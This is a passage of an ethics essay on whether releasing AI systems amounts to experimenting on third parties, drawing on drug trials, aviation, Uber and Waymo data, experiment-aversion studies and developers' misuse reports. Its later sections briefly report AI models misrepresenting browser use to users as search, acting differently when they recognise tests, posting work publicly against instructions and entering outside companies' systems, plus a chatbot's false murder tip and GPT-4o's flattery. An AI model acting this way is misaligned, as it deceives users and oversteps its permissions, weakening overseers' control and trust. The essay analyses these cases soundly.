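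This answers only part of Mizrahi's case. Trials with volunteers can show whether a chatbot flatters people, misleads them or makes them lonelier, and OpenAI had run a study of that kind before it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Such trials would miss most deliberate misuse, but that doesn't justify skipping them for the harms they can detect.

Aircraft are a better comparison for risks to third parties, because a crashing airliner can kill people on the ground. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the safety of civil aviation partly to redundant safeguards and partly to a limited number of competent organisations running standardised machines and keeping meticulous records of failures that killed nobody. Hardly anyone opposes strict control of aviation, because everyone can picture the crashes that would happen without it. The developers of the most capable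 AI systems are also few and competent, but they have no shared practice of recording near misses, and there is much less agreement about what a serious AI accident would look like.

Approval can also fail. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests would run the same risk.

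Drug companies prove safety in advance and also learn from use, though defenders of iterative deployment sometimes write as though a developer must choose between the two. Approval sets a minimum standard for what the public may be exposed to. As Mizrahi mentions, companies then run a further phase of trials after a drug has gone on sale, to study it in more people and for longer.

### The appeal to limited foresight

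Van de Poel starts from the control dilemma, which comes from a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. When a technology is new, a government does not know enough about its harm to justify controlling it. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling). Companies have invested, people have arranged their lives around the product, and many of them will fight to keep it.

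With AI this can happen within months. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, whose flattery had caused the trouble that spring, with a newer model. So many users objected that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

One way out of the dilemma is to predict better. Wildavsky and Wildavsky call this a strategy of anticipation and argue that it usually requires too much knowledge, because the regulator has to know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making something else worse. Van de Poel adds that people making predictions tend to focus on thrilling scenarios. His example is "grey goo", Eric Drexler's idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all matter on the planet. Drexler later came to think this unlikely and wanted people to focus more on other problems with nanotechnology.

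The alternative is to make mistakes while they are still small. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument for this in politics. Planners who redesign a whole society at once cause effects they did not foresee and then have to improvise. Popper preferred what he called piecemeal social engineering, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes as changing one institution at a time to deal with a concrete problem, then comparing the results with what the reformer expected. Keeping the change small matters because, when many things change together, nobody can tell which change caused which effect.

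Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in 1959 by looking at how officials make decisions. As Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* summarises him, officials can't agree on how to rank their goals and have no time to study every option, so instead of choosing the best one, as they do in theory, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one. Lindblom called this "muddling through" and thought it was a good method.

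Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, applied the idea to technological risk. He thought people learn to avoid or survive large dangers by accepting small ones. He called the ability to recover from harm "resilience". It requires wealth, knowledge and organisation, which a society can use against dangers it never predicted. Forbidding every trial that might go wrong also prevents people from acquiring these resources.

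Together these arguments make a strong case against requiring proof of safety before anyone may use an AI system. OpenAI could not have learned from laboratory tests everything that hundreds of millions of people would do with ChatGPT. But the arguments are a much weaker defense of how developers have actually released their systems.

Popper probably wouldn't have called the launch of a general-purpose chatbot piecemeal. Within a few years, ChatGPT simultaneously changed how people in most of the world write essays, search for information and look for comfort. To learn how it affected teenagers' reading, researchers now have to separate its effect from those of other chatbots, phones and everything else that changed. A small pilot, such as OpenAI's test of longer outputs with a few customers, is much closer to what Popper meant.

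Popper also denied that pleasure can cancel out suffering, especially when one person gets the pleasure and another suffers (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Few people would accept this without exceptions, since it would rule out most roads, which benefit many people but injure some. But it means that Popper can't be cited in support of the view that a better product justifies injuring third parties.

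According to Genus and Stirling, Lindblom expected the people a policy was likely to affect to take part in its small steps, and he relied on their constant adjustments to each other to prevent the worst mistakes. Collingridge went further and wrote that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". Collingridge never explained how to work out in advance which groups would be affected, the same difficulty that made representatives hard to find for chatbots. Still, the tradition behind gradual introduction gives outsiders much more power than AI developers give them.

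Trial and error also works only if people notice the errors and can correct them. Collingridge therefore preferred technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to fix. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that letting control lag behind expansion counts as a success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

A run of trials without an accident can also make a technology seem safer than it is. Krohn and Weyer describe how the United States launched the space shuttle several times before anyone had confirmed that it was reliable enough to carry people, because proper tests beforehand were expensive. Those flights were then used to justify lower reliability standards. The first crews had ejector seats, which were later removed. A developer whose last three releases caused no visible disaster may also be tempted to lower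 its standards, especially if it never learns of most harm to third parties.

A developer who argues from limited foresight, saying that only release can reveal what a system does, also concedes that the release is an experiment, at least in van de Poel's sense. The other two arguments were meant to avoid this concession. The remaining disagreement is about how to run the experiment.

Ulrike Felt, Brian Wynne and colleagues drew this conclusion in a 2007 report for the European Commission. They agreed that testing before sale can never reproduce all the conditions of use, so some experimenting on society is unavoidable. But they objected, in a passage that van de Poel quotes, that citizens are enrolled without negotiation "in experiments which are not called by name". They thought that public institutions should at least admit to these experiments, and that people would then reasonably ask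 who designs them, who interprets the results and who may veto them.

One of the report's examples shows why it matters who is asked. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of the English Lake District. Government scientists announced that it would not be a problem for sheep farmers, because they assumed the soil would quickly lock the caesium away. Clay does this, but the hills are peat, and the sheep went on eating contaminated grass. Restrictions on selling the sheep damaged the farmers' livelihoods for years. The scientists were slow to learn from the mistake because they hadn't realised they were testing an assumption about soil. OpenAI similarly overlooked an assumption in its A/B test of GPT-4o in April 2025.

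Van de Poel's sixteen conditions are one answer to such questions. In *Responsible Management of Social Experiments*, Robaey and Simons (2015) compared existing policies with six values that such experiments ought to respect, and found that the policies especially neglected justice. This is a reasonable worry about AI too, because the people who learn from a release are often not the people it hurts.

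### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest comparison to AI releases, because they run on AI, improve through use and endanger people who never ride in them. Philosophical Disquisitions described them in 2016 as the one area of digital technology where developers were clearly moving to a more careful, experimental approach, but a self-driving car still killed a pedestrian in 2018.

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and had not been designed to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving and relied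 on a human operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at her phone.

The board mainly faulted the operator for failing to watch the road, but it also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber was in Arizona partly because of a dispute with California over permits. In December 2016 it had started carrying passengers in test cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. We can't conclude that California's rules would have saved Herzberg, since Uber could have got a permit and made the same mistakes. But the case shows how a company can leave a place that sets conditions for one that doesn't, and a chatbot company could do so without having to move any vehicles.

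Herzberg was also closer to being a research subject than most victims of misuse are. A company tests cars on public roads because it wants the cars to meet real pedestrians doing unexpected things. The test would be much less useful on empty roads. In Walen's terms, Uber was using the people its cars encountered, though it did not want to hit any of them.

In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test self-driving cars with a human driver inside, another to test without one and a third to deploy the cars to the public. To carry paying passengers it also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. It must have insurance or similar cover for at least $5 million, and during testing it has to report every collision within ten days. Pedestrians never consented to this individually, but the state decided for them, which is roughly the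 collective permission that Steel describes. Not everyone thought the state represented them. In August 2023 the commission let two companies run paid driverless taxis around the clock throughout San Francisco, over the objections of city officials.

Waymo, Google's sister company, which now dominates the business in America, has since produced the best evidence that this sort of trial can succeed. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over comparable distances, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those numbers imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*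 (2026) reported that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. If so, pedestrians and cyclists, who never asked for these cars, have gained the most from them.

Waymo has an interest in this result, but an independent study found a similar one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, examined roughly 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That rate implies about 64 crashes, so chance could shift it by around a quarter in either direction, but it would still be far below the human rate. The greater uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than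 data for human drivers.

The figures also cover too few miles to show whether Waymo causes more or fewer deaths than human drivers. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only three or four over Waymo's whole distance.

An average can also hide a particular weakness. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and another had tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV said that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit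 in the construction closure. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, and the ban was the second time that year that safety problems had interrupted its freeway service in California.

The ban may have been too cautious, since more people could be injured if passengers switch to cars with human drivers. Whether that happens depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways, which the overall figure doesn't show. But a road worker behind a row of cones is entitled to more than evidence that cyclists downtown are safer. The DMV acted before anybody was hurt, and it could protect that worker without shutting down the whole service because it had attached conditions to permits that Waymo needed.

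### What a chatbot release lacks

A developer releasing a chatbot usually decides for itself when the system is ready. It may test the system thoroughly and start with a small group, as OpenAI often has, but in most places no official has to agree before it moves to the next stage. Waymo also tests its cars on closed courses and expands in phases, but a regulator can refuse to let it continue.

Reporting rules for AI exist, but they cover less. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines mostly in terms of catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model. An incident in which a chatbot encouraged a user to kill his mother would probably not qualify. The European Union's AI Act has a broader duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. But developers can report only the incidents they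 find out about, and they seldom hear about fraud victims the way Waymo hears about a dented car.

No one has a figure comparable to Waymo's 82% for chatbots, either. Calculating one would require a count of injuries, a measure of use such as miles driven, and a rate for people doing the same thing without AI. Developers know how many conversations people have with their systems, but nobody knows how many of those conversations hurt someone, or how many frauds the same users would have committed and how many delusions they would have developed without a chatbot. Without such figures, a developer can't show that its product is safer than what it replaces, even if it is.

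Regulators have occasionally stopped a chatbot. Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI from processing Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. But the authority was enforcing privacy law, and it interrupted the entire service. An order equivalent to a freeway ban would switch off one dangerous function, such as altering photographs of real people, and leave the rest working.

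Agents resemble cars more closely than chatbots do, because they act on outsiders directly and leave a record of each action. A government could require developers to get permission before releasing agents on the open web, to report accidents, and to give each agent an identifier that works like a number plate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip, the Philadelphia police had no way to tell that it came from a machine or whose machine it was.

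### What may set AI apart

AI spreads faster than most earlier technologies. Cars took decades to become common, and even smartphones took years, because companies had to build and sell each one. An AI developer can release a new feature in an afternoon to everyone who already has its app. The faster a technology spreads, the more people use it before its harms are discovered. If the number of people using a feature doubles every week and its harm takes eight weeks to come to light, about 250 times as many people will be using it by then. If the number of cars on the road doubles every two years, it grows by only about 5% in eight weeks. Software is also faster to correct, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, but a developer can't correct a problem until someone notices it.

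AI's breadth makes it harder to test. California can check whether a car drives safely on a certain kind of road, but no single test covers a system that writes code, comforts the lonely and edits pictures. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the technologies that are too loosely defined to regulate easily, because a rule covering the whole category will restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. The article also finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people choose to use a technology, as with smartphones. Breadth therefore separates AI from drugs and aircraft, but not from phones or the internet. It is not a good reason to do nothing, but it is a good reason to regulate particular functions, as the European Union did with "nudification" apps.

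AI developers are also unusually open about releasing systems to learn from them. Apple presented the iPhone as a finished product. The practice is not new, since other software companies have long kept their products in permanent beta and Waymo's permits include one for testing. Announcing it doesn't make a release any more dangerous, and a company that kept quiet would deserve no gentler treatment. But a developer that has announced an experiment can't say, as a carmaker in 1920 could, that it had no idea its product was one. It can fairly be asked what it expects to happen, what result would make it stop and who else will see the results.

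Finally, releases differ in how far they can be undone. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, which makes the model easier to withdraw than a million cars. But the images it has already made will stay in circulation, and a school that has stopped setting essays may not start again. If the company has let people download the model, it can't switch it off. The attackers whom Britain's NCSC described in November 2026 were using models of this kind. Releasing a model for download is therefore the hardest kind of release to defend as trial and error, because the developer can't correct the mistakes it learns about.

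## The reply that withholding a system also does harm

Withholding a system has consequences too. People who would have used it go without, the developer doesn't learn how people would misuse it, and society is less prepared for the more capable systems that come later. Defenders of iterative deployment can say that critics count the harm a release does but overlook these harms.

How much harm withholding a system does depends on what withholding means and what else is available. Few critics want a system withheld permanently. Mizrahi asks for trials first and Bengio for a licence first, so the harm is usually that of a delay or a smaller release. If a rival already offers a similar chatbot, a developer that holds back its own deprives users of very little, but it also protects third parties very little, because a fraudster can use the rival's. So a developer that says someone else would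 have released the same thing anyway weakens its own claim that people need its product.

### Benefits forgone

By 2022 OpenAI had seen "massive productivity improvements" in tasks such as copywriting and summarising, and uses that had not been feasible before, such as making sense of large collections of written feedback. It said these changes sometimes destroyed jobs and sometimes created them, and admitted that it did not understand the net effects well. A company that doesn't know how much good its system does on balance can't know how much harm a delay would do.

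Some benefits protect people against the same harms that worry the critics. Millions of people ask ChatGPT about suspicious messages, investment offers and websites, according to Techzine's *OpenAI reports growing misuse of AI by states and criminals*. Without ChatGPT, some of them would presumably have lost money. But the figure doesn't show how many people avoided a loss, and nobody seems to have compared it with the number of frauds in which a chatbot helped the fraudster. ChatGPT also protects only the people who use it, while anyone with a phone can receive a fraudulent message.

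Self-driving cars are a much clearer case of a delay that would have hurt outsiders. If Waymo's calculation is right, keeping its cars off the road until now would have led to hundreds more crashes with injuries, including injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. Chatbot developers may be doing just as much good, but they have no comparable figure.

### Misuse that nobody had planned for

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3. The misuse went well beyond the propaganda the company had feared most, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had sometimes been slow to act because it had no clear policy on the misuse it was seeing.

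Both of these abuses are familiar. Spam for dubious pills is about as old as email, and a former spam investigator could probably have predicted it. Experts can list the ways people might abuse a system, but they have more trouble guessing which will be common, and a company needs to know that to decide what its staff should work on.

OpenAI also learned much of this while GPT-3 still had a waiting list, so the best-known evidence that developers learn from deployment comes largely from a limited release.

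More recent misuse reports contain similar surprises. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, propaganda, scams and weapons development. Anthropic found the risk more pronounced across a cyberattack as a whole than in exploit-writing alone, because AI lets attackers work faster, reach more targets and get deeper into each one with fewer resources. Many commentators had concentrated on the danger that AI would produce large numbers of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Anthropic agrees that this is a danger, but a developer that had guarded only against it would have left the other steps of an attack unprotected.

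In a June 2026 analysis, Anthropic reported 13,873 observations of malicious activity. Each fitted a category in an existing framework for describing attacks, but the framework had no category for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous attackers. The company used the findings to update the classifiers that detect misuse. Staff would probably not have found this gap by attacking their own model, since they would likely have planned their attacks from the same framework.

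These reports include only the misuse that the developer caught, and Anthropic says it picked notable and novel cases, so readers can't use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. Each developer may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

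One detail in Anthropic's report also supports the critics. Only one of its cases involved the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and that was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Those models may have had better safeguards or fewer customers, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. But the company was still learning from the misuse of its weaker models, and it had written in June that such findings were a guide to how attackers would probably use stronger ones. If so, a developer can hold back its strongest model for a while and keep learning from those it has already released.

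### A society less prepared

If developers keep improving their systems in private, the public will eventually encounter a much more capable system without having practiced on weaker ones. A school that first saw a chatbot in 2026, for example, could not have learned from the clumsy essays chatbots wrote in 2022. This harm is plausible, but it is the hardest of the three to measure, and it depends on OpenAI's assumption that each system resembles the next.

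People can prepare for some effects of an AI system without having access to it. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about points in a plane (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Mathematicians could learn what the model was capable of before they could use it. An announcement like this can prompt a university to rethink its courses or a parliament to hold hearings, but it won't teach a bank clerk to recognise a cloned voice.

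Access doesn't guarantee preparation either, because time to adapt helps only people who use it. The attacks that Britain's NCSC described exploited weaknesses that were already known.

### Whether people just dislike experiments

A defender can also argue that the critics are partly reacting to the word "test". If people object to testing an unproven policy on half the population but accept imposing it on everybody, their objection would prevent anyone from learning about the policy's effects without preventing people from being exposed to them.

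This seems to have happened to Pearson Education, a company that makes teaching software. It randomly gave students at different schools one of three versions of a program for mathematics and computer science. Two versions displayed encouraging messages and the third displayed none. There was an outcry when the press found out. Nobody seems to have objected to the earlier software, which had no messages, and probably nobody would have objected if Pearson had added them for every student. Students who got no messages attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have assumed that the messages would help and given everyone a worse version.

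*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to introduce 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The decision-maker either chose policy A for everyone, chose policy B for everyone, or ran a randomised experiment to compare the two. The researchers picked pairs of policies that people considered acceptable and about equally good, and none of the descriptions mentioned consent.

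In the first study, a hospital director wanted to reduce deadly infections from catheters by reminding doctors of the standard precautions. On average, participants rated printing the precautions on doctors' badges 3.9 and putting them on posters 4.4. They rated assigning patients at random to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster only 2.7. The pattern recurred in most of the other settings, though it was usually weaker. For two ways of getting employees to save for retirement, 19% of participants objected to each policy and 37% to the experiment. For designs of self-driving cars, 12% and 19% objected to the policies and 28% to the experiment. A scenario about basic income showed no clear difference.

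Meyer and colleagues then tried to find out why. To test whether people dislike leaving treatment to chance, they described a walk-in clinic where some doctors always prescribe one blood pressure drug, others always prescribe another, and patients see whoever is free. Chance already decided which drug a patient got, but participants still rated a formal experiment lower. The gap was about 30% smaller, and it almost disappeared when the researchers repeated this study on another survey platform. Education and scientific literacy made almost no difference, and staff at a large American health system reacted much as the public did, so ignorance was not the explanation.

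The participants' reasons sound much like the objection to AI releases. In the four studies where the researchers classified written comments, 24% of those who read about an experiment complained that it treated people as "guinea pigs", played with lives or otherwise experimented on them. Only one of the 791 people who read about a policy made that complaint. Objections that nobody had told the patients or asked their consent appeared in another 18% of comments on the experiments, compared with fewer than 1% of comments on the policies. Yet patients in every version received the same untested treatments without anyone asking them.

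### How well the finding has held up

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn argued in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) that the ratings could look like this even if nobody minded experiments. They imagined giving people a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but a random choice between them is unacceptable to 60%. They said the experiment should be compared with whichever policy each person likes less.

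Meyer's participants had rated only one option each, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the comparison by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven of nine scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment's average rating was 3.48 and the less popular policy's was 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They attributed the other two results to how the scenarios were described. Only the people who read about the hospital experiment learned that the director could have used both badges and posters and was leaving some patients without one of them for no stated reason.

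Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, dealt with the statistical problem by showing the same people both policies and the experiment. The study had 1,955 participants and five scenarios. In every scenario except the one about self-driving cars, participants on average rated the experiment below the policy they personally liked less. This included the scenarios on genetic testing and retirement savings, where Dietvorst's reanalysis had removed the effect. Overall, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which is hard to explain by dislike of one of the policies. But people were divided, with 44% ranking the experiment as the worst option and 37% as the best.

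Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies of medical scenarios that Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis then ran. In one, they directly repeated one of Meyer's studies and found the same aversion. In the other six, they changed the wording, offered more ways to respond and recruited people in several Western countries, and they found no general aversion. They concluded that the original studies were too narrow to support a general claim.

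Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that Mazar's team had changed too many things at once for anyone to tell which mattered. Some of the team's measures had shown aversion and others had not. Participants also had to rate several hospitals on six scales each after reading long descriptions, and may have stopped paying attention. This is a fair criticism, but if the effect can disappear when people read longer descriptions and answer more questions, it may not be very strong outside surveys either.

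The best evidence on that comes from *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025), for which the researchers asked Germans about a scheme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When participants had to pick the most morally appropriate option, 39% chose a randomised experiment over using either of two policies for everyone. In another group, asked what they would do if they were in charge, 61% chose the experiment. The researchers then told 500 more people that one participant's choice, drawn at random, would decide how the scheme treated 200 real households, and 72% chose the experiment. So did 67% of 75 officials and charity workers who run or design such schemes.

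Chlond and colleagues also let participants earn money later by predicting how the policies would perform, so some may have wanted the information for their own gain. Still, people who have moral doubts about an experiment often seem willing to run it once the results are useful to them. These studies suggest that some people dislike experiments more than the policies in them, but how many depends heavily on the question asked.

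### What the aversion studies mean for AI

The studies apply most directly to A/B tests. People who learned that OpenAI had tried its flattering model HH on a sample of users might well be angrier about the test than about the general release, even though the release exposed far more people to it. A company that expects this reaction has a reason to skip the test or keep it secret, and Meyer and colleagues feared that policymakers would do the same. Critics who want companies to be careful should avoid making such tests sound worse than releasing a model without them.

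But most AI releases have no untreated comparison group, because everyone gets or can get the new system on the same day. In Meyer's terms, this is policy A for everybody, which her participants mostly accepted. A dislike of randomised comparisons therefore can't explain why Mizrahi or Taylor objects to the release of a chatbot. Some of their support might come from a dislike of the word "experiment", which Meyer and her colleagues suggest may have bad associations. If anything, Meyer's results should make us worry that the public is too relaxed about untested changes that reach everyone at once.

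The policies in these studies, such as posters and approved drugs, were also ones that people had already judged acceptable. An AI release that makes fraud easier is not acceptable to the people who are defrauded as a result. Showing that a participant's opinions are inconsistent also doesn't settle which one is wrong. A participant who accepted the policy but objected to the experiment could become consistent by objecting to both, and Meyer and her colleagues allow that it is often reasonable to demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

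### How many conversations it takes to learn

The argument that only a large release can reveal rare misuse is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose that each conversation with a new system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being used to do someone serious harm. The chance that *n* conversations include no such case is (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*n*/1,000,000</sup>.

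A trial of 100,000 conversations would then have a 90.5% chance of finding nothing. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the developer would need about 3 million conversations. A popular chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would reach that number in about 45 minutes. At that scale, there would also be about 100 cases a day, so about 1,000 people would be harmed if the developer took ten days to fix the problem.

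This supports the defenders on one point, since the small trial would probably have missed the problem. But most of the thousand victims contributed nothing to the discovery. The developer would probably have seen its first case within the hour, and nearly all the others would have come while it worked on a fix. If it had given the system to a random 1% of its users, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing a case within three days, and then about one victim a day until the fix was ready. That makes about 13 victims instead of 1,000, though the other 99% of users would have received the system about two weeks later.

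All this assumes that the developer recognises every case. If it notices only one in fifty, it needs 150 million conversations for a 95% chance of noticing any, and by then about 150 people will have been harmed. These numbers are the same at any speed of release, though the full release reaches 150 million conversations in a day and a half and the 1% release takes five months. A slow release therefore doesn't reduce the number of people harmed before the developer notices, but it spares most of those who would be harmed afterwards.

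Five months is a long time to keep a useful product from 99% of its users, and this is the defenders' strongest point in the example. But the length of the wait depends more on how often the developer detects harm than on the size of the release. If the developer detected one case in five, it would need about 15 days to notice the problem with a 1% release, and about 15 people would be harmed in that time. Better ways for victims to report harm could therefore teach the developer more than a larger release would.

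An early trial can be even less informative than the calculation suggests, because a developer's invited testers probably include fewer fraudsters than the public does, and fraudsters need time to find out what a system is good for. But many harms are much more common than one in a million. If a chatbot dangerously flatters users in one conversation in a thousand, 3,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. The team that had tried OpenAI's model already thought it was sycophantic, so the company didn't need 500 million people to discover this.

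### Who gains and who pays

Even if a release does more good than harm in total, it may harm people who don't benefit from it. One user may write reports twice as fast, while a woman who loses her savings to a fraudster who used a chatbot may have gained nothing from the release. The fact that others gained more than she lost doesn't give her a reason to accept the loss.

The critic has to be careful about which losses to count, though. Robertson (2020), in *The Ethics of Research That May Disadvantage Others*, argues that research is typically permissible when it helps its participants compete for something scarce, such as a ventilator, a good grade or a win in court, even though other people may lose out as a result. He distinguishes this from research that harms bystanders directly, for example by infecting them. By this distinction, a copywriter who loses a client to a rival with a chatbot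 has lost a competition, while the victim of fraud has been harmed directly. The copywriter may still deserve help from the government, but she has a weaker complaint about the release.

Many people can be both harmed and helped by the same system. Someone who is at risk from fraudulent messages may have a doctor who uses the same chatbot to check a diagnosis. It is reasonable to hope that, if the benefits spread widely enough, nearly everyone will gain more than they lose over time. But a company can't assume this for people who have no access to its product, and it will be little comfort to those whose losses are large and sudden.

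The critic can add that harming people is worse than failing to help them, and that releasing a good chatbot leaves some people worse off, while withholding it leaves them as they were. Most of us think we may decline to give a stranger £100 but may not take £100 from him to give someone else £110. If that is right, a release that harms third parties is justified only if its benefits are much greater than the harm.

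The distinction between harming and failing to help is less clear for AI than for money. A developer whose system is used for fraud has supplied a tool to the fraudster, which is usually less bad than committing the fraud but worse than doing nothing. The distinction also depends on who withholds the system. A developer that waits is failing to help, but a government that forbids a release is stopping someone else from helping. Patients who die waiting for a regulator to approve a good drug have a stronger complaint against the regulator than against a company that never invented it. So the distinction is a better argument for developers to wait voluntarily than for governments to make them wait.

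Withdrawing a system differs from withholding one because people already rely on it. OpenAI met resistance from users when it removed GPT-4o. A developer that justifies an early release by saying it can always withdraw the system should expect similar resistance.

### Learning without a general release

The critic also answers that developers can get much of the evidence more safely, most simply by paying people to attempt misuse. In the calculation above, serious misuse appears only once in a million conversations because almost no one attempts it. If a developer pays a hundred people to each make fifty fraud attempts a day with a new system, it gets 5,000 attempts a day with no real victims. Volunteers can also play the targets, if they know what they are agreeing to.

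Paid attackers try only what they or their employer can think of, and they have less to gain than real criminals. But criminals also seem to be less inventive with AI than one might fear. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who added AI to their existing work rather than building new schemes around it, including a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work more efficiently and without errors. Someone who already knows how such networks operate could probably anticipate much of this use.

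OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer method, which is to replay past conversations. The company takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Software then searches the new answers for bad behaviour and estimates how often it will happen after release. Users never receive the new answers, so nobody is hurt if one is harmful.

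OpenAI studied this with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. Before releasing its model GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and it checked them after the release. Across all the models studied, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. The worst errors were much larger. When a behaviour was about to become much more or less common, replay predicted the change substantially better than the difficult test questions OpenAI uses for launch decisions.

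Replaying old conversations can also find problems nobody was looking for. One of OpenAI's models had started using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to users as a search. It was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the company found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and replay would have caught it before release. Old conversations also look real. Models now often recognise a test and may behave better because of it, but GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests only about one time in twenty, roughly as often as it did real ones.

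Replay would still have missed the problem in the example above. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and that a run of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Old conversations also come from people who were using an older model. If a new model is the first that can plan a convincing fraud, the records will include few requests for one. Because the replay stops after one answer, it can't show what the user would have done next or what would have happened to anybody else.

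Agents are even harder to simulate, because the new model may try to open a file or visit a website that has changed since the original session. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, and when that model had enough information about the original situation, the simulated sessions were almost impossible to tell from real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the paper on the method, still calls tool use the hardest case.

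Replay also depends on earlier releases, because it uses conversations people have already had with a chatbot. OpenAI used only those of people whose settings allow it to improve its models with their data, which is a weak form of consent when that is the default. A company with no users could use public collections of conversations. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from one collection, WildChat, and got forecasts that were less accurate but still useful. The method therefore gives developers a good reason not to use the public for the first test of each new version, at least for common failures, but it doesn't show that they could have learned as much if nobody had ever released a chatbot.

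A developer can look for failures that appear only in real work by starting with a small group of closely observed users. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures its tests had missed, and that it had paused access and improved its safeguards before restoring access. The company reasonably took this as support for iterative deployment, but it supports the critics at least as much, because finding the failures didn't require any member of the public to use the model.

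The test did affect some people outside the company, however. The model posted its work to a public software project against instructions, and other participants built on it before they could have known how it got there. Nobody seems to have been hurt, and the model's idea was good. But other models under test in 2026 got into outside companies' systems. Outsiders also have less chance to object to an internal test than to a release, because the developer doesn't have to announce the test.

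## Independent review and the conditions for an acceptable release

Since nobody can ask every third party for consent, the critics' argument now depends on the claim in the other half of step 3 that a risky experiment without consent needs independent approval. Step 4's claim that AI releases have neither consent nor approval was nearly true when Mims and Mizrahi wrote in 2023, but by December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had invited outsiders to examine their models. Whether this counts as independent approval depends mostly on what the outsiders can do when they find a problem.

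### What review does in medical research

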